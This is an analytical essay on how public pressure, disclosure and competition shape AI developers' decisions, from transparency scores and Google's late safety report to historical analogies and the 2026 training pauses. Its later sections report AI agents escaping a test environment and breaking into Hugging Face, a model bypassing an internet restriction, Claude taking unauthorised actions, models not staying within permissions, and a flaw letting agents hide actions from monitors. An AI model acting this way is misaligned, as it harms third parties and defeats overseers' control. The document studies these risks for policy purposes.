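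*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' average score for openness rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Public grading seems to have encouraged disclosure, since every company graded in both 2023 and 2024 disclosed something new. Most of the new information came after the graders asked companies to submit reports, which suggests that a direct request can achieve more than press coverage of a low score. The fall is harder to interpret because the team had replaced many of its questions and added companies, including the low-scoring xAI, but some of it reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

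The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. The three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Corporate buyers can ask questions before signing a contract, which may do more to encourage openness than disapproval from many subscribers who pay twenty dollars a month.

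### Google's late safety report

Google broke or nearly broke a safety pledge in 2025, and the case drew enough attention to show what public shaming can do. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in testing. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat its rivals by "meaningful margins", and published nothing about the model's safety tests. A Google product head said on 3 April that the report was missing because the release was "experimental". By then, according to TIME, Google had already offered the model to all its free users.

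Fortune (2025) reported the apparent breach on 9 April. Google published a short document a week later, 22 days after the release. Critics called it meagre, and on 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version that gave test results and mentioned outside testers without naming them. The company told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

The press may have hurried Google, but Google's own schedule explains the timing of the first document about as well. Google had said it would report when the model left the experimental stage, and PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* notes that a "preview" version came out on the same day as the document.

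Google's disclosure of who tested the model is better evidence that pressure had an effect. In April, Fortune asked whether the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model, and Google did not answer. In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI accusing Google of breaking its word. Google then told TIME that it had given the institute the model, but only after the public release, and it named three private testers. It took five months of pressure to get information that Google should have disclosed under the Seoul pledge anyway.

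The pledge to report set no deadline, so Google could publish late and still claim to have kept it. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the letter asked for a fixed timetable and for deployment to be defined as the moment the public gets access. PauseAI accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment, and used the word "explicitly" only for Google's silence about governments.

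Other developers had done much the same. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, and it published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had picked Google because its AI laboratory is in London. This fits Baron's theory, which predicts that activists will choose targets for reasons other than how badly the targets behave.

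Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. The Stack linked to a separate safety report in its launch coverage, and Google DeepMind said in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that the card included more information than earlier ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, complained that the outside testers were still anonymous. Early in 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a slower and stronger mode of Gemini, again without safety results. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google said its rules didn't strictly require any, but that it had run extra tests and would share them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google gave only a brief summary of its tests for severe risks. The improvement had lasted about one release, and Google never withdrew a model from users during the dispute.

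### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Companies sometimes abandon AI systems, and public objection is only one of the reasons. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) used a public database of AI incidents and controversies to identify 91 systems that their owners had dropped between 2016 and 2025. They also surveyed people who build or manage AI, who described 12 abandoned projects. Most projects were abandoned for more than one reason.

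| Factor in the decision | Public incidents (91 systems) | Survey (12 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from users, staff, campaigners and others | 45 | 6 |
| Law and regulation | 37 | 1 |
| Technical and data problems | 23 | 11 |
| Organisational priorities | 10 | 8 |
| Money, computing power or expertise | 4 | 6 |

The survey column leaves out five projects that went ahead even though respondents thought their employers should have abandoned them. The paper's counts for public incidents also vary slightly, with the count for feedback given as 48 in one place.

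Among the public incidents, objections ranked second and played a part in about half the cases. They were usually anger on social media, criticism from civil rights or privacy groups, or investigative reporting. In the survey, technical trouble ranked first by a wide margin and feedback tied for third. Much of that feedback may have come from colleagues or clients rather than the public.

The two columns differ mainly because of how each set of cases came to light. Systems enter the database because somebody complained about them, and 85% of those listed had already been in use. Most of the survey projects were abandoned before anyone outside the organisation could form an opinion of them. Twelve is also a very small sample, and the volunteers who answered may not be typical. Still, anyone who learned about abandoned AI only from the news would think ethics and protest mattered far more than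 they do inside organisations.

The database also gives a rough idea of how often controversy leads to a system's withdrawal. It held 2,109 entries when Chappidi and Singh searched it, so their 91 cases are about 4% of the total. The true share could be higher, because some entries don't concern an AI system and the database may not record every withdrawal, but it would have to be many times higher to match the impression that the famous reversals give.

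Some apparent abandonments were temporary or partial, and the study excluded them. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued running them in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software that screens job applicants, removed the part that analysed faces and kept the rest. Few of the abandoned systems resembled a frontier model, and a city that drops a surveillance system gives up much less than a developer that abandons its next model.

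### Nuclear power

Earlier technologies allow comparisons over decades, and their outcomes are known. Nuclear power was highly visible. A reactor takes years to build, stands in one place and needs a public licence, so opponents knew where to direct their objections.

American utilities placed their last reactor order for about thirty years in 1978, before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which people often treat as the start of nuclear power's decline in the United States. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1974. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected, interest rates were high, and construction costs had risen sharply. The effects of protest and cost are hard to separate, because lawsuits, hearings and stricter safety rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build.

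The end of new orders took a long time to affect output. Utilities finished many of the reactors they had begun, and the nuclear share of American electricity rose from about 11% in 1980 to about 19% in 1990.

Anti-nuclear opposition had different results in other countries. Austrian voters narrowly rejected a finished plant in 1978, and it never opened. West German protesters occupied a building site at Wyhl in 1975, but Germany closed its last reactors only in 2023. France also faced large protests but kept building reactors until they supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. In 1986 the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in four democracies and attributed much of the difference to political systems. American and West German opponents could use courts and licensing to delay projects, while the French state was centralised enough to push them through.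 Construction also continued in places where the objectors had no say, such as China, which had no commercial reactor in 1990 and more than fifty by the early 2020s.

The comparison with AI fails for three reasons. Austria's refusal of nuclear power decided what happened at its own plant, but people in a country that refuses to host AI training can still use, or be harmed by, a model trained elsewhere. A movement that needs 48 years to win is also of little use in a takeoff that lasts two years. Finally, a developer with automated research might pull further ahead each year, whereas a country that kept building reactors didn't, because reactors can't be used to design better ones.

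### Genetically modified crops

European shoppers stopped genetically modified food much faster, although they could not see or taste the difference between modified soya and any other soya. A clearly labelled purée of modified tomatoes sold well when two British supermarket chains put it on sale in 1996.

Two events that year changed public attitudes to genetically modified food. The British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, which destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators. Then American soya arrived with modified and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not choose. Campaigners had been organising against genetic engineering since the 1980s and were ready to take advantage. By 1999 the main British supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own-brand food, and the EU had stopped approving new modified crops, a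 freeze that lasted until 2004. This took about three years, and nobody had shown that the food had harmed anyone. An AI warning shot may therefore be less necessary for creating social pressure than many people assume, if campaigners have organised beforehand.

Rachel Schurman and William Munro, who studied the campaign, emphasise the role of the supermarkets. A few large chains competed for the same customers, and each was afraid of being the last to sell food that shoppers distrusted. Their decisions also affected the seed companies. Monsanto shelved a modified wheat in 2004, largely because North American farmers feared losing buyers in Europe and Japan.

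Genetically modified crops still spread outside Europe. Farmers planted them on fewer than two million hectares in 1996 and about 190 million in 2019, mostly in North and South America. European farmers also fed their animals imported modified soya. European pressure redirected the industry and probably deprived it of some products, but did not stop it.

Banks, hospitals and software companies that build AI models into their services are a rough equivalent of the supermarkets. If several of them refused a developer's models at once, the developer would lose far more than it does when individuals cancel subscriptions. But a supermarket could switch to ordinary soya at little cost, and shoppers gained almost nothing from genetically modified soya, since most of the benefit went to farmers and seed companies. People who use AI benefit from it directly, and a bank that gave it up would have to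 find another way to do the work.

### Human cloning

Human cloning is the clearest case in which restraint held. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and newspapers immediately asked whether people would be cloned next. Within two weeks President Clinton had barred federal money for cloning human beings. European countries began to sign a treaty against it in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

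Governments and scientists gave up cloning to produce human babies but kept the technique's other uses. Laboratories went on to clone cattle, horses and pets, and in 2018 Chinese researchers announced that they had cloned monkeys. Other researchers cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells, without trying to start a pregnancy.

People also gave up little by not cloning humans. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so trying the same with people would have meant many miscarriages and perhaps badly damaged children. Few people wanted a clone, and no country would have become richer or stronger by making one. Cloned babies might well have remained rare or non-existent even without an outcry. A similar consensus proved weaker when more seemed to be at stake. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists broadly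 agreed that nobody should do this yet, but one willing laboratory was enough to break the norm. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

A developer that stops improving its models gives up money and its lead over rivals, while a laboratory that declined to clone a baby risked neither. Within AI, OpenAI's erotic chatbot is a closer parallel to cloning, because the company could drop it without giving up the underlying model.

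## What insiders say about pressure and about models kept from the public

Reporters can find out that a company has shelved a chatbot or published a safety report late, but they seldom learn how it decides what to do with its most capable model, because few outsiders know the model exists. Industry researchers and executives can describe these decisions, though they have reasons to describe them favourably.

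### What researchers expect companies to do

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked them whether, if AI could significantly speed up AI research, companies would release such models or keep them internal.

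Twenty people answered clearly. Ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend, for example on the company or what governments did. According to the abstract, however, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. Adding all six undecided people to the ten gives only 16, so the two figures must have been counted differently. The wording may explain some of the gap, since a researcher can expect more secrecy without expecting companies to withhold their best models altogether.

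Neither figure is a good estimate of what AI researchers in general believe, so the reasons people gave are more informative than the counts. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% accepted. Even in a random sample, ten out of twenty would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters. The team also used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

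The most common reason for secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a model able to speed up research would help competitors too. In ten interviews, people mentioned limited computing power, which a developer has to divide between customers and its own experiments. One former employee of a frontier developer guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. At that rate, customers would have to pay ten times what the computing cost before it made sense to serve them. In six interviews, people thought companies would want to stop others from misusing the model or copying it through distillation, training a cheaper model on its answers.

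The main reason for expecting release was money, which came up in ten interviews. A startup founder said that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue to get it. In seven interviews, people suggested that governments might intervene to stop a company from keeping such a model to itself. One researcher at a frontier developer imagined an FBI raid. Others pointed out that customers know of profitable uses in their own fields that an AI company would never think of, or doubted that a company could keep its methods secret when staff change jobs so often.

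A company could also sell a weaker model distilled from one it keeps private. The public would then see regular improvements without ever seeing the best model.

In these interviews, the public matters mainly as a source of revenue, which pushes companies towards release. Public disapproval is not among the common reasons on either side. This is only weak evidence that researchers think public outcry makes little difference, because the interviewers didn't ask about it.

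### What company leaders say moves them

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes pressure from job candidates. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he claims, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he calls the process a "Race to the Top".

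Recruits can plausibly influence a company because skilled AI researchers are scarce, and a company notices when it loses several of them for the same reason. Recruits can also ask about things that customers never see, such as how the company tests its internal models, so their pressure might affect internal work that boycotts and bad publicity mostly don't affect.

But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. The claim also helps him answer a common criticism of Anthropic, that a company worried about AI is speeding up the race by competing in it. If competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices, its success looks good for safety. He admits that the effect is strongest for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". That admission deserves more weight than the rest because it counts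 against his own company.

Amodei gave a more specific example in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, a promise to adopt stricter safeguards as its models become more dangerous, and that the others "all followed suit" within a few months. The dates only partly support this. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind the next May, but Meta and xAI took until February 2025. By then, governments at the Seoul summit had persuaded developers to promise such policies. Anthropic's example probably influenced OpenAI, but it can't fully explain the later policies.

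He also told the CFR audience that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because the company was unsure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, which makes the delay fairly credible. The company's motives and Amodei's statement that the delay had real commercial consequences are harder to check.

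Public outcry can't have caused this delay, because hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew about the model. OpenAI's public release of ChatGPT may even have helped end the delay, because Anthropic could no longer prevent a race by holding Claude back. Anthropic released Claude less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

Other testimony gives competition a larger role. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report for the US State Department, drew on conversations with more than 200 people, including some at frontier developers. It concluded that competition keeps pushing developers to invest in capabilities at the expense of safety and security, even though executives and staff openly acknowledge the dangers. This is consistent with Amodei's account, since a company might copy a competitor's safety policy to attract recruits while spending most of its money on keeping up.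 Harris and colleagues also had a conclusion to promote, since they wanted a new agency with the power to license AI. The people they spoke to included security experts, cloud companies and officials from three governments, so it's unclear how many worked at the developers.

Staff who disagree with their leaders may be penalised for saying so. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped these terms within days of press reports about them. In that case, public pressure changed an internal policy and made it easier to get later testimony from former staff.

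### The months between training and release

When people first tried ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, a much stronger model. Field and colleagues note that the company reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In the three and a half months between the two releases, millions of people formed their first impression of modern AI from the weaker model.

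A company can also publish what a model has done without letting anyone use it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school mathematicians. Mathematicians could check the proofs OpenAI published, but not how often the model failed on similar problems or how much computing each proof had taken. The model's identity also caused confusion. Field and colleagues describe it as a version of GPT-5, but OpenAI's researchers said at the time that it was a separate experimental model and that they didn't plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months.

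Results of this kind show only that some system was able to solve Olympiad problems at least once. That may be enough to alarm an expert, who knows how hard the problems are, but it is less likely to affect someone who has never tried one and can't try the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic told the public a great deal about Claude Mythos Preview but wouldn't release it for public use. Its staff had an early version from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic wrote that it had come to use the model "quite broadly". It often gave the model more freedom than earlier ones, with less frequent human involvement.

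Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and repair software flaws. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system with a reputation for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

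Outsiders could check only a small part of this. Anthropic couldn't safely publish the details of a flaw until it was repaired, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that 99% of the flaws still needed repair. Anthropic had not yet said how many of the flaws had been validated. For many of the unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from an unreleased document. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed since April, but this can't prove that the flaw is serious. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox are better evidence, because Mozilla could test the model's findings on its own software.

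Carvão (2026) calls the launch "a departure from how proprietary frontier models have been released so far" in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*. Anthropic said it restricted the model because it didn't yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. As with GPT-2, the public learned about the model and the restriction at the same time, so public outcry can't have forced the decision. Many researchers had thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2, but this time at least one independent expert, the software developer Simon Willison, agreed with the developer in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic still planned to earn some income from the restricted model by charging participants once they had used up $100 million in free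 credits.

Amodei believes that Mythos Preview changed the policy debate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls struggling for years to persuade policymakers to act, because the AI of the day looked to them like an ordinary technology. He thinks Mythos Preview proved "beyond doubt" that AI had become strategically important to nations. He reports that many policymakers then became more open to action, and welcomes an executive order from President Trump as a step towards a greater role for government.

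He is not a neutral witness, because he was praising the importance of his own company's product in an essay that accompanied its proposals for new laws. Other events in the same months could also have influenced the order. Still, the model could plausibly have influenced the policy. Large banks and software companies could test it on their own systems, and officials take such companies seriously. Anthropic had also discussed the model's abilities directly with the US government.

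If Amodei is right, the model changed officials' views without having much effect on the public. The Annenberg panel was surveyed once before the announcement and once after, and opinion on regulating AI hardly changed. ChatGPT affected opinion because people used it or read about others using it, while Mythos Preview may have affected policy because a few dozen well-connected organisations used it. A developer that chooses who can use a restricted model therefore has some control over who hears about its abilities from someone other than the developer.

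The restriction kept this level of ability from the public for only nine weeks. A related model became generally available on 9 June as Claude Fable 5, according to the website mythos.one. These events partly support both groups in the interview study. Anthropic kept a powerful model from most people, as half of the twenty had expected, but the public soon had a comparable one.

### GPT-5 and the appearance of a stall

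People can also take a disappointing launch as a sign that AI progress has stalled. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of high expectations. On the first day, the software that chose which version of the model answered each question broke down. Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. Many customers were also angry about losing GPT-4o, a complaint unrelated to GPT-5's capabilities.

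Two days later David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI at the time, wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. He argued that people who predicted a fast takeoff had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading models were performing at similar levels. He was right about the models on sale, but they were poor evidence of what developers had internally. Less than three weeks before the launch, OpenAI had announced the mathematics model it was keeping back.

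GPT-5 also looked like a small advance because OpenAI had released several better models since GPT-4. Though much better than GPT-4, it was only slightly better than the latest of them. Casual users were also unlikely to be impressed, because a chatbot that already gives good answers about recipes and emails can't improve much on those questions. The improvement shows up in hard mathematics or long programming tasks, which most people never attempt.

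The disappointment's practical effect is uncertain. Some people who wanted regulation feared that it had undone much of their work with policymakers. It had no clear effect on public opinion, since concern about AI in Pew's annual polls barely changed over the following year. If it did harm, it was probably through its effect on officials such as Sacks, who could act on their impression immediately.

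That impression was also short-lived. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eight months after the launch of GPT-5, and Amodei describes officials becoming more willing to act. If each new release makes officials more worried or more relaxed, developers can influence them by choosing what to release and when. A company that wanted less scrutiny could sell modest models and keep the impressive ones private. There is no sign that OpenAI intended this with GPT-5, which embarrassed the company.

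### Why internal use escapes scrutiny

Developers' safety policies have focused on testing models before public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares this to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which work well because the main danger is to the customer. METR argues that such testing is not enough for advanced AI. Before release, thieves could steal a powerful model, staff could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's wishes while in use inside the company. A test just before release would come too late to prevent any of these.

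The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, studied what Anthropic published about its model Mythos Preview. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before allowing wider internal use. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic's partners therefore received a better-behaved model than its own staff had used, and outsiders know about the earlier versions only because Anthropic chose to describe them.

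Stix and colleagues wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* for Apollo Research, which studies the risk of AI systems deceiving the people who run them. They argue that secrecy is part of the appeal of internal use, because a company can automate its research while "being sheltered from external oversight and competitors' eyes". Only the company's staff see an internal model, and they usually have to keep quiet about it, so it gets none of the customer complaints or outside testing that a released model does.

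Two dangers concern them most:

- A company might use an AI system with undesirable goals to do its AI research. The system could pass those goals on to the models it helped to build, and the company might be relying on the same system to check the work.
- A company, or a few people within it, might gain enormous power from AI before any government or competitor realised what had happened.

Some industries face rules long before they sell anything. An American laboratory that wants to keep certain dangerous pathogens has to register with the government, even if it never makes a product. Stix and colleagues draw lessons from such industries and recommend that AI developers and governments set rules for the internal use of AI systems.

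But secrecy has limits. The researchers in the interview study pointed out that staff leak news and that AI companies like to boast. The Hugging Face break-in brought an internal test into public view. A company that sold nothing would also soon struggle to pay for its computers. And holding a model back can protect people, as Anthropic claimed with Mythos Preview. The warning in *AI Behind Closed Doors* is therefore more convincing about the months before release than about a permanent split between public and secret AI, though in a fast takeoff a few months might be all that mattered.

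### What disclosure and embedded evaluators could reveal

The public learns little about internal models under current rules. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. California requires summaries of internal risks, but these go to a state emergency office, not the public.

Companies' own policies leave them a lot of discretion. Anthropic introduced a new version of its scaling policy on 24 February 2026, the day its staff first got access to Mythos Preview. The policy calls for published risk reports that cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. A reader later asked whether the February report should have mentioned Mythos Preview, but under that wording the answer depends on Anthropic's own judgement. A fixed trigger, such as more than a hundred employees using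 a model for two weeks, would leave less room for argument.

Several researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed preferred disclosure to fixed limits on what AI may do. They suggested that companies should have to report how far AI has automated their research and say more about their internal models. One forecaster said he would see it as a sign of a fast takeoff if companies kept many very advanced systems for internal use only. Outsiders can't look for that sign unless companies have to report such systems.

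Written reports still depend on the company's honesty and on its choice of what to measure. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees, could check those reports. Amodei writes that they have begun work at Anthropic, which promised in September to admit them. They could find out which unreleased models exist, what those models are allowed to do and how much research the models carry out. They could also check whether staff follow the 14-day wait before a new model helps with research.

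Such checks would remove one of the main obstacles to social pressure on internal work, which is that activists can't tell whether a company has met their demands. If an evaluator could confirm that a company had slowed its research, a campaigner could credibly offer to end her campaign in return. But the evaluator would need to be free to publish the finding without the company's approval. An evaluator who reported only to the board or the government might still make the company's models safer, but customers, recruits and journalists would know no more than they do now.

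## The training pauses and the withheld model of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed some of the internal work that customers and campaigners rarely see, and both called on the whole industry to slow down. These pauses matter more for a takeoff than any dispute over a chatbot, because they affected how the companies trained their strongest models. If social pressure caused the pauses, it can influence much more of what AI companies do than the earlier disputes suggest. But the companies also learned alarming things about their own systems in those months, and they might have acted for that reason alone.

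Training a frontier model starts with *pretraining*, a long stage in which the model learns to predict text. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well. The table lists the main restraints the two companies announced.

| Restraint | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August pause | Two weeks | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests |
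| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The run itself | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic, summer halts | Several weeks | Riskier RL training, outside hacking tests, some new product features | Other training |
| OpenAI, September pause | 20 September to 1 October | Training the most capable models and running them internally with tools | Security tests by teams of AI agents |
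| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September, with no announced end | Public release | Frontier training, from 1 October |
| Anthropic, next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining | Releases of models it had already trained |
| Anthropic, general release | Until it gets better at spotting misuse | General release of new frontier models | Sale of earlier models |
| Anthropic, waiting period | 14 days for each new frontier model | Use of the model in research on more capable successors | Safety and security research |

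### The break-in and the August pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Fortune (2026), they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

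OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this as an immediate response. The company restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

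On 28 July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,178 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a TechCrunch article. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI if that became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. It is hard to treat the letter simply as pressure from staff on their employers, because some signatories also helped decide what their companies would train.

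Sam Altman's public position also changed that summer. In 2023 he had criticised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, saying it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In a podcast after the Hugging Face break-in, he said AI development might have to slow down so that society could prepare. He compared the break-in to science fiction and said no earlier incident of the kind had struck him so strongly.

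OpenAI announced its two-week pause in RL training on 18 August, after it had ended, so the training must have stopped by 4 August. The main reasons it gave were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI formally decided on 7 August that Astra might be at that level. The pause had already begun, so that decision can't have caused it, though earlier test results could have.

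Beyond the pause itself, OpenAI's new precautions require extra computing and can interrupt work for as long as the company keeps them. OpenAI began monitoring far more of its models' activity during research, and estimated that this added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Staff are supposed to stop the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

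OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted its largest planned RL run on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, according to AFP. The August pause may have delayed Astra, but the model still reached its first customers sixteen days after OpenAI announced the pause.

Anthropic described its own halts on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended riskier RL training for several weeks, after finding that Claude had taken unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams paused new features. Each team had to meet security targets before returning to its usual job.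 Pretraining researchers also worked on security and safeguards, which could slow the next model even without a formal pause in its training.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began transferring engineers to security in April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. This was three months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the transfers began before the summer's incidents gave the public a reason to demand them.

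### The September calls and the second pause

In "An Alien Mind", an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki argued that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an "existential debate" inside OpenAI over how fast the race could safely go.

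On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought the Hugging Face agents would have been catastrophic if they had been more capable and just as badly aligned. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay doesn't calculate how likely this is.

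In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act independently in any coherent way, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later models. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the common objection that pauses only postpone the same danger, but it also means that a pause's value depends on the research done during it.

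He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this could break competition law, so they would need help from governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways of checking that each side complied.

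Altman replied in detail two days later. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that he supported pacing but said it did not mean stopping. He saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before starting. OpenAI now wrote a "safety case" before any frontier RL run that it expected to make a model much more capable. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough to go ahead. Altman thought governments were most clearly needed for agreements between countries. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also welcomed "deliberate pacing".

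President Trump rejected a slowdown. He said the United States had to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*. The companies calling for restraint therefore had little reason to expect the federal government to impose it soon.

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training got past a restriction meant to keep it off the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI gave this as the reason for the September pause in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The pause covered the training of the company's most capable models and their internal use with tools, so it was broader than the August pause.

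During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for other ways out of its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that OpenAI had left connected for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October. It now trains frontier models on saved copies of web pages, without live internet access. OpenAI plans to keep this restriction until it trusts its safeguards, so the restriction may matter more than the eleven days of lost training.

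OpenAI did not disclose until 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported faults they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One fault could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the faults that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

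GPT-6.1 Astra became the best-known model that OpenAI held back. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the public release planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still names it as an example of a model held back to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before the decision, so it still had a new model to sell without the upgrade, and withholding GPT-6.1 probably cost it less than withholding GPT-6 would have.

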